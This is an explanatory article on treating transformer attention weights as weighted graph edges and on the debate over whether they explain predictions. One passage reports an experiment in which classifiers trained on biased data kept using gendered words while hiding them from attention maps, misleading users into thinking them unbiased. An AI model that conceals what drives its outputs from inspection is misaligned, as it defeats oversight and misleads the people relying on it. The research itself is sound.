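# Reading attention weights as graph edges between tokens and time steps

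## How attention turns a sequence into a weighted graph

Attention is a component of neural networks that process sequences such as sentences, share prices or hospital measurements. For each position in the sequence, an attention layer computes a set of non-negative weights over positions that add up to one. The layer then mixes information from the positions in those proportions. Each weight links one position to another, so the whole set can be drawn as a network diagram, with positions as points and weights as arrows of different thickness. Researchers have used such diagrams, or shaded grids of the same weights, to see which words or moments a model used to reach its output. Since 2019 they have argued over how far the weights support that reading, though they agree on how the weights are calculated.

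### Positions, queries, keys and values

A sequence model works on an ordered list of items, each with a position in the list. In text, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a time series they are time steps, and in an event record, such as a patient's history of diagnoses, they are events. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) reviews methods for explaining models of all these kinds of data together, because the data are all ordered. A time step can hold several measurements. If a model puts heart rate, blood pressure and temperature into one position, a weight on that position applies to all three together.

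Inside the network each position has a vector, a list of numbers, written $x_i$ for position $i$. The standard recipe for computing weights from these vectors comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. The layer multiplies each $x_i$ by three matrices, whose entries training has set, and so obtains a query, a key and a value:

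$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query belongs to the position that reads, and the key to the position that it may read. Their dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(s_{im})}$$

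Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over every position $m$ that $i$ may read. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ offsets this growth. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients are so small that training barely changes the model.

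Softmax gives every permitted position a weight above zero, because exponentials are always positive. Adding the same amount to all of a position's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so a weight measures only how well one key matched relative to the others.

Many models also restrict which positions can attend to which. A language model that writes from left to right is trained to predict each next token, and it would learn nothing useful if a position could attend to the token it is supposed to predict. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. With this causal mask, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

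For example, consider one head (one set of the matrices above) with three positions under a causal mask. If position 3 has scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 against positions 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum of 10 gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Position 2 can attend only to position 1 and itself, and scores of 0.41 and 0 give them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever its score.

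### Heads, layers and the residual stream

Each position computes a sum of the value vectors, multiplying each one by its attention weight. In the example, position 3 computes $0.7v_1 + 0.2v_2 + 0.1v_3$. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, then maps this sum back to a vector of the same length as $x_3$.

A layer usually contains several heads, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer. Each head's queries, keys and values had 64 numbers each, compared with 512 in $x_i$. They used several heads because a single head averages all its inputs into one mixture. With several, a position can take different kinds of information from different positions.

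The original paper joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is the same as giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the results:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_{h} W_O^{h} \sum_{j} A_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}$$

The index $h$ runs over the heads. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) The heads add their outputs to the old vector, and Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. Their rewriting also separates two operations: the weights $A^h$ mix positions, and the product $W_O^h W_V^h$ transforms each vector on its own.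 Elhage and colleagues develop this division into a head's QK circuit and OV circuit.

After the attention step, each transformer layer applies a small feed-forward network to every position separately. Attention is therefore the only place in the model where information moves between positions, which largely explains why people who want to trace that information start with the attention weights.

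### The weight matrix as a graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of nodes joined by edges, and an adjacency matrix is a square table that records which nodes an edge joins. In the simplest version the entries are 0 or 1. If the edges differ in strength, the entries are numbers, and if the edges have a direction, the entry for a pair depends on which node comes first. An attention matrix fits this description without any alteration. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian*, read $A_{ij}$ as the weight used in updating node $i$ with information from node $j$, so that row $i$ lists everything that arrives at $i$. The matrix of the example is:

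| | from position 1 | from position 2 | from position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| into position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| into position 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| into position 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

As a drawing:

```
   +----------------- 0.7 -----------------+
   |                                       v
  [1] ----- 0.6 ----> [2] ----- 0.2 ----> [3]
self 1.0            self 0.4            self 0.1
```

The graph has six attention edges:

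- 1 → 1, weight 1
- 1 → 2, weight 0.6
- 2 → 2, weight 0.4
- 1 → 3, weight 0.7
- 2 → 3, weight 0.2
- 3 → 3, weight 0.1

Each arrow points from the position being read (the key) to the position reading it (the query), the direction in which information moves. Papers differ on this convention. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws arrows the same way, but *Geometry of Reason* (2026) describes the same number as a weight from the query to the key, and *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) runs its edges from each layer back to the one before. The numbers are identical under either convention, but the meaning of a phrase such as "outgoing weight" depends on which one is used.

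Each row of the matrix sums to 1, but the column sums can differ, and here they are 2.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Position 1 looks like the hub of the graph partly because of the mask, which allows all three positions to attend to position 1 but only one to attend to position 3. The mask also makes the weight of the edge 1 → 1 equal to 1 for any input, since position 1 can attend only to itself.

The mask also determines which edges exist. Wu and colleagues treat the mask as the directed graph and point out that softmax cannot fully remove any edge the mask allows. A causal mask over $n$ positions allows $n(n+1)/2$ edges, which is six for three positions and 500,500 for a thousand. Under a sliding-window mask, each position attends to only a fixed number of the most recent positions. With the same mask and length, two different sentences have the same edges and differ only in the weights. A published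 picture with only a handful of arrows therefore shows the edges left after someone applied a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.15 removes only 3 → 3, while a cut-off of 0.3 also removes 2 → 3, so position 3 appears to attend only to position 1.

The drawing shows the vectors at position 3 before and after the layer as one node, but they are different objects. A stricter picture has two columns of nodes, with every edge running from the first column to the second. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) accordingly describes the causal graph as bipartite, meaning that its edges only join one set of nodes to another. The two-column picture also makes it easier to see that the matrix omits the residual connection. Position 3's weight on itself is only 0.1, yet its old vector passes through in full because the residual stream adds the head's output to it.

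Treating attention as a weighted graph connects it to graph neural networks, which work on data that are already graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In these networks, every node updates its vector with messages from its neighbours. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, shows that one type, the graph attention network, uses almost the same equations as a transformer, except that it sums over a node's given neighbours instead of all tokens. The comparison is mathematically exact, but a molecule's bonds are supplied before the network runs, whereas a transformer computes its edge weights afresh for each input. An attention edge therefore primarily describes the computation, and linking it to a relation in the data requires separate evidence.

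Each head in each layer produces one such graph. The encoder of the original translation model, which processes the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads and so produced 48 graphs per sentence. Its decoder, which writes the translation, produced 48 more over its own output and another 48 from the source to the output. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Because there are so many graphs, many analysts merge the heads of a layer into one graph, as in *Geometry of Reason*. Merging discards information about what each edge transmits. Lin and colleagues prove that the joint output of all heads equals one pass over the averaged graph, up to a constant factor, provided that each edge gets its own transformation matrix, which blends the heads' $W_V W_O$ products in proportion to the weight each head put on that edge. Two edges with the same average weight can therefore transmit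 different things if different heads supplied the weight.

### One attention layer or many

Attention is older than the transformer. It was first added to recurrent neural networks, and much of the early evidence about its weights comes from them. A recurrent network processes a sequence one position at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, at each step. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) uses a typical set-up. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. The model then uses a single query, which may encode a question about the text, to give each hidden state a weight. A final layer takes the weighted average of the states and outputs, say, "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

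The graph of such a model is a star, with one arrow from each word's hidden state to a single central node. Each input has one set of weights, and all the information that reaches the prediction travels along these arrows. The star is harder to interpret than it looks, because the recurrent network has already mixed information from the surrounding words into each hidden state. The arrow from the fifth word may therefore also carry much information about the fourth and sixth.

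Self-attention, the form used in transformers, takes queries, keys and values from the same sequence. Every position supplies both a query and a key, so the attention weights form a full square matrix. Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrent network altogether. One reason they gave was that a recurrent network needs more steps to connect two words the farther apart they are, while a self-attention layer without a mask connects any two directly.

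Stacking such layers reintroduces the mixing because, as Wu and colleagues note, positions from the second layer on read vectors that earlier attention has already transformed. In the example, position 2 leaves the first layer with content from position 1 added to its own. If position 3 reads position 2 in the next layer, some of what it receives came from position 1, but the second layer's matrix shows this only as an arrow from 2 to 3. A deep transformer can therefore have many paths between the same two words, some direct and some through intermediate positions. A star has only one arrow per word, so results about one design may not apply to the other.

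### Where attention heatmaps came from

The habit of reading weights as explanations began in machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and lost quality on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a system that computed a new weighted sum of the source words' hidden states for each word of the translation. On an English-to-French test, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. They also printed the weights as a grid of grey squares, with English words along one side and French along the other. A bright diagonal ran across the grid and bent where the two languages order their words differently. For "European Economic Area", the model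 started from "Area" to produce "zone" and then worked backwards. They wrote that such a grid shows which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word".

The grid persuaded people because it resembled the word alignments long used in statistical translation, which are tables that pair each word with its counterpart in the other language. A reader with some French could check the picture by eye. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles made a systematic check by comparing attention weights with the output of a conventional alignment program. In five language directions, the source word with the largest weight was the aligned one for between 72.5% and 78.0% of words. For German to English the figure was 14.9%, although the translations were good. The weights seemed to be shifted by one position, and Koehn and Knowles knew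 of no intuitive explanation. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) found that weights and alignments differ partly because attention also gives weight to context words that influence the translation.

By then the practice had spread. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, showed an image-captioning model's weights as bright patches over photographs, with one picture for each word of the caption. They presented this as a way to visualise what the model "sees". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", but only for tasks with an alignment between input and output, such as translation or summarisation. Three years later, Jain and Wallace quoted the sentence without that limit as the common view of the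 field. They had the impression that people working on translation seldom stressed interpretability. They set out to test claims about tasks such as classifying reviews and medical notes, which have no word alignment to check a heatmap against.

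## What an attention edge can be taken to claim

People who disagree about whether attention explains a prediction often mean different things by "explanation". Some want to explain a single prediction, while others want to explain how a model behaves in general. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the papers that responded to Jain and Wallace. In most of these papers, researchers chose one or two tasks to test, and the model designs differed between papers. Researchers in one area often did not cite those in another.

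An arrow from position $j$ to position $i$ can stand for at least five claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What a person asserts by drawing the edge | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | In this head, position $i$ gave position $j$ this weight | Only an error in reporting the number |
| Content | Content of a size that matches the weight moved from $j$ to $i$ | The contribution is much smaller or larger than the weight suggests |
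| Dependence | The model's output depends on the edge | The output stays the same without the edge |
| Reason | The edge exists for a stated reason, such as a match between two names | The weight stays the same without the stated cause |
| Data | The edge matches a relation in the data, such as a verb and its object, or a drug dose and a later fall in blood pressure | The edge appears without the relation, or the relation without the edge |

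### Five claims about one sentence

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name (here, "John") 99.3% of the time. Their measurements are averages over such sentences.

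**Weight.** Three heads in late layers, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, do much of the final step. At the last word, "to", they give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. This claim is true by construction because the model uses the weights in its calculation. Someone could still misreport the number, for instance by presenting an average over several heads as the weight of one.

An edge adds the vector $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the reading position, and the length of that vector depends on the transformed value $W_O v_j$ as well as the weight $A_{ij}$. A weight of 0.7 on a transformed value of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 3 adds a vector of length 0.6. The more weight the name movers gave a name, the more they wrote in the direction that raises that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also simulated what a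 head would write if it attended only to a single name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five results in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads attend to names in the same way, so their edges would look the same in a drawing, but they write in the opposite direction and lower the score of the name they read.

**Dependence.** Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removed the edges from "Mary" along with everything else these heads wrote. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as a difference in scores, fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Yet the preference dropped sharply when they replaced only what a name mover sends directly to the output, holding the other heads' outputs fixed. The name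 movers therefore supplied much of the score in the ordinary run, although the model kept most of its preference without them. "The output depends on this edge" can mean that the edge contributes to the output or that the model needs the edge, and only the first is true here.

Outputs can also differ when the attention weights are nearly the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares runs in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with runs in which it used the word. Where most failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. Averaging over heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

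The experiments suggest that the name movers give "Mary" a large weight mainly because the model suppresses the competing name, "John", rather than because Mary is receiving the drink. Four heads in earlier layers read the second "John" and write information that changes the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues disrupted this information, weight shifted from "Mary" to the first "John". This account may not hold for every version of the sentence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of attention separately for each prompt. In GPT-2 the causes varied with the order of the two names, and in Pythia, another small model, they varied with minor changes of wording.

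The edge appears to follow repetition, which coincided with grammar in the original sentences because the name that appeared only once was always the indirect object. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. Mary was still the recipient, but the model now preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. These figures measure predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about the edge, but they fit the mechanism, since the suppressing heads also attended to the second "Mary".

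### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to evaluate these properties separately. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

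A reader who expects the answer "Mary" will find the arrow from "Mary" plausible both in a name mover and in a head that lowers the score of "Mary". The arrow is faithful in both heads as a record of where each head attended, but only in the name mover is it faithful as a sign of what raised the score of "Mary".

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness and showed that common tests rest on unstated assumptions. For example, tests that erase parts of the input assume that those parts contribute independently. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with model components. If two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both may have a large one.

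Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so there will always be inputs on which it is wrong. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They applied the same standard to models called inherently interpretable, a label some researchers had given to attention.

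### An explanation and the only explanation

One of Jain and Wallace's objections was that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

Suppose a classifier takes a weighted average over three words, whose hidden states would push the output to 2, 4 and 6. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 4, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. If the trained model computed the first set, it did rely mostly on the middle word, even though the second set gives the same output. The second set does refute the stronger claim that only a heavy weight on the middle word could have produced 4. Such alternatives are easy to find in long texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that an average film review in one of the data sets has 179 tokens,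 which the classifier reduces to a single number.

They partly accepted the objection, agreeing that if an explanation has to show how a model relates inputs to outputs, it matters whether the same model could produce several different sets of weights for the same prediction. They concluded that the answer depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

Bibal and colleagues also report a broader objection from Grimsley and colleagues (2020), who argue that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. The GPT-2 experiments partly address this objection by isolating the direct path from a head to the output. But they did so by intervening on the model, so they do not show that the weights alone are enough for a causal explanation.

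### Ranking inputs and tracing routes

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, found that people often wanted attention weights to show which input words mattered most to a prediction. The intended user of the explanation was usually a model developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a convincing one. For that goal and user, Bastings and Filippova saw no good reason to choose attention over input saliency methods, which were designed for this purpose.

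One such method, occlusion, replaces a word's vector $x_j$ with zeros and measures how much the score $f$ of the predicted class changes:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_n) - f(x_1,\dots,0,\dots,x_n)$$

Another method, gradient × input, calculates $\nabla_{x_j} f \cdot x_j$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_j} f$ measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the word's vector. Multiplying it by the vector estimates how much the word contributed to the score.

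Saliency methods such as gradients typically cover the whole computation, from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes only one step, and the vectors it weights may already combine information from several inputs. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves. Convenience is not a good reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model.

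This is a strong argument against using raw weights to rank inputs, but it does not cover every use of an attention edge. Saliency gives one number per word. For the GPT-2 sentence, it might show that "Mary" and the second "John" both matter, but not that one group of heads attends to "John" and steers a later group towards "Mary". Describing that route requires edges, each with a head, a layer and two endpoints. Bastings and Filippova themselves called the role of attention a perfectly justified subject of research. However, Wang and colleagues could not establish the route from the edges alone, and had to intervene to find out what the heads wrote and whether it mattered. Kadem and Zheng likewise treat attention pictures as a source of hypotheses and interventions as the way to test them.

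Saliency also has problems, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledged. Erasing a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may fall because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. A list of saliency scores also shows little about how words combine.

Bibal and colleagues replied to Bastings and Filippova that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations, and that the debate had already led to methods for making them more faithful. Both points are reasons to keep working on attention, but neither shows that attention can rank inputs well.

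Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, provided evidence that it can, once someone has worked out which heads to trust. Their method scores a piece of the input, $s$, by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ sets how much that head counts. To learn the coefficients, they hid random parts of the input and fitted the scores to predict how the probability of the answer would change. This took 2,000 training examples with 32 rounds of hiding each, but scoring a new example requires no further hiding.

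On summarisation and question answering, the scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that require many removals for each new example. For one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini, they did much better than a plain average over heads. They also beat a gradient method, but that method used only the size of the gradient, which measures what Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity rather than contribution, so the result does not settle whether attention outperforms the better saliency methods. It does show that attention weights can help predict what the output depends on if they are first calibrated with removal experiments.

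### Why trust is a poor test

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 psychology participants among nine groups and showed them an image classifier's predictions about birds. Five groups also saw heatmaps highlighting parts of each photograph, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw none. The participants then guessed which images the classifier would get right and which wrong. Akula and Zhu used the accuracy of these guesses to measure justified trust and reliance.

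The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. Participants did significantly better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on what would have to change for the classifier to answer differently. Average usefulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 9, ranged from 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps and from 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

Despite its title, Akula and Zhu's paper is not evidence about attention weights. The classifier, VGG-16, is a convolutional network with no attention layer, and the heatmaps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. Bastings and Filippova discuss relevance propagation as one of several saliency methods, without endorsing any of them, so the result counts at least as much against saliency maps. Akula and Zhu assumed that the heatmaps were faithful, and chose image classification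 because earlier studies had found that such maps matched feature importance there. Magister and Liò (2026) note in *Concept Graph Convolutions* that faithfulness was not tested.

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, showed people real attention weights. Five medical experts each classified 200 research articles with help from the transformer XLNet. Its final-layer attention weights, averaged over heads, determined which words were highlighted. The experts generally found the highlights unhelpful, rating them at most around 3 out of 5, while they rated the model's predicted probability above 4. The ratings also varied with the graphic design. For systematic reviews, highlights averaged 2.58 as background shading but 1.75 as bars under the words. Five people are a small sample, but changing the format cannot change how faithful the underlying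 weights are.

An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Trust in attention maps can also be misplaced. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained text classifiers on gender-biased data while penalising attention to gendered words such as pronouns. The classifiers kept using those words, but the words no longer showed up in the attention maps, so users believed the models were unbiased.

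## The argument that attention weights do not explain predictions, and the replies

Jain and Wallace expected faithful attention weights to agree with other measures of how much each word mattered. They also expected the prediction to change when very different weights were put on the same words. Neither expectation held consistently in their models, so Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Most critics accepted the measurements but disputed whether faithful weights have to behave this way. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from small recurrent models with one or two attention layers, and only some of it applies to transformers.

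### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models on question answering and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main models used a recurrent encoder. For comparison, they trained models with an encoder that processed each word separately, so each hidden state held information about only one word.

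They ranked the words of each input by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word, a method called leave-one-out. To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$. If $C$ is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The table shows average correlations with attention, with a range where the classes of a task differ:

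| Task | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| bAbI (questions needing two facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

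The last column suggests that the encoder causes much of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace suspected the same, since a recurrent encoder mixes information from different words before the model computes any weights.

Jain and Wallace also considered whether noise had lowered the correlations. A 179-word review has 15,931 pairs of words, and most of those words may hardly matter, so their ranking could be close to random. But this noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures agreed better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. SNLI was the one exception. They acknowledged that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

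Wiegreffe and Pinter, who disputed the rest of the argument, found this part convincing. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, did not. A low correlation counts against attention only if the other measures are reliable, and reliable measures should agree with one another. They compared five newer methods:

- LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on partly masked copies of the input
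- Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a blank input to the real one
- DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of a method called SHAP, which reuse Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively

They applied these methods to a recurrent model like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT they combined the attention weights of all layers using rollout, which multiplies the layers' matrices together. The table gives the range of average $\tau$ values. Its last column leaves out the two pairs of methods that share an implementation, since those pairs would be expected to agree.

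| Model and task | Attention with the five methods | The five methods with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.20–0.25 | 0.56–0.74 |
| Recurrent, SNLI | 0.22–0.32 | 0.16–0.27 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.13–0.25 | 0.07–0.14 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.14–0.22 | 0.06–0.15 |

For the recurrent model on film reviews, the five methods largely agree with one another but not with attention. The objection is therefore weak for the kind of model and task behind much of Jain and Wallace's evidence. In the other three rows, the methods agree with one another no better than they agree with attention, so a low correlation gives no particular reason to reject attention. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18 on DistilBERT.

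Neely and colleagues also doubted that every prediction has one correct ranking of the input words. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it is unclear which word matters more. Kendall's $\tau$ can also be low even when heatmaps look similar. For one sentence from a film review, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between methods was 0.01.

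They recommended trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match human intuition for the intended use. That would test whether an explanation is plausible, but Jain and Wallace were asking whether it is faithful. Changing the model's computation and measuring the effect on its output tests faithfulness more directly.

### Removing the heaviest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased a chosen attention weight by setting it to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. For example, removing the largest of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

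They erased weights on hidden states and left the words in place. Their test is therefore easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's, because a weight only has to mark an important hidden state, regardless of which words supplied its information.

Their main models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. These models attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and Serrano and Smith tested only the weights on sentences. For each document, they compared removing the most heavily weighted sentence with removing another sentence at random. The table shows how often the model changed its decision, as a percentage of documents:

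| Data | Both removals changed it | Only removing the heaviest did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 87.7 |

In the remaining 1% to 3% of documents, only the random removal changed the decision. Removing the heaviest weight therefore changed the decision more often than removing a random one, but usually neither did. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to reveal the topic. A sentence can contribute to a decision that the model would have reached without it, as the name-mover heads in GPT-2 do.

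To allow for such repetition, they removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should put the items that drive the decision at the top, so that few removals are needed. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. Removing items by attention weight often changed the decision sooner than removing them at random, but much later than using either gradient order. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster than attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as it was slower.

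This comparison favours gradients in one respect. A gradient shows whether more weight on an item would count for or against the winning class, which an attention weight can't show because it is never negative. A model may give a large weight to a sentence that counts against its decision, and removing that sentence would only strengthen the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could instead mean influence towards any class. They also found that gradients were not always better at picking the single most important item. In 14 of the 24 models they tested, removing the item ranked highest by gradient changed the decision less often than removing the one ranked highest by attention.

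The encoder mattered here too. Serrano and Smith tested models with a single attention layer over words. Models with a recurrent encoder often kept their decisions until a large share of the words was removed. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side. With no encoder, attention weights were generally as good as gradients or better. Recurrent encoders apparently spread the evidence for a decision over many hidden states, so few states are essential. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

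### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested their second expectation by changing the weights while keeping the hidden states unchanged. First they shuffled each input's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They measured the change by total variation distance (TVD), which for a yes-or-no classifier is the change in the probability of "yes". Many predictions barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words.

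Then they searched for what they called adversarial weights, $\tilde\alpha$, which differ as much as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ but give nearly the same output $\hat y$. For a single alternative, the search solves

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they put weight on entirely different positions. The permitted change $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many inputs, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review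 a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set.

For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, however, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicate diabetes and the model has to attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a model computes its attention weights with components trained jointly with the rest of the model, so the weights are not free parameters. Jain and Wallace substituted adversarial weights separately for each input and did not show that any trained model would produce them. A model that put its weight on "was" in one review would need different parameters, which would also change its weights on other reviews. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the model's own attention component might score the adversarial weights as unlikely.

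Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an explanation need not be the only one, and they proposed four tests that take the whole model into account. One was to train a model with equal weights on all hidden states. If it performs as well as a model with learned attention, they argued, the task is a poor test case: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses positive cases or raises false alarms. Equal weights reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They therefore dropped the last two, both news tasks, including the one where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations.

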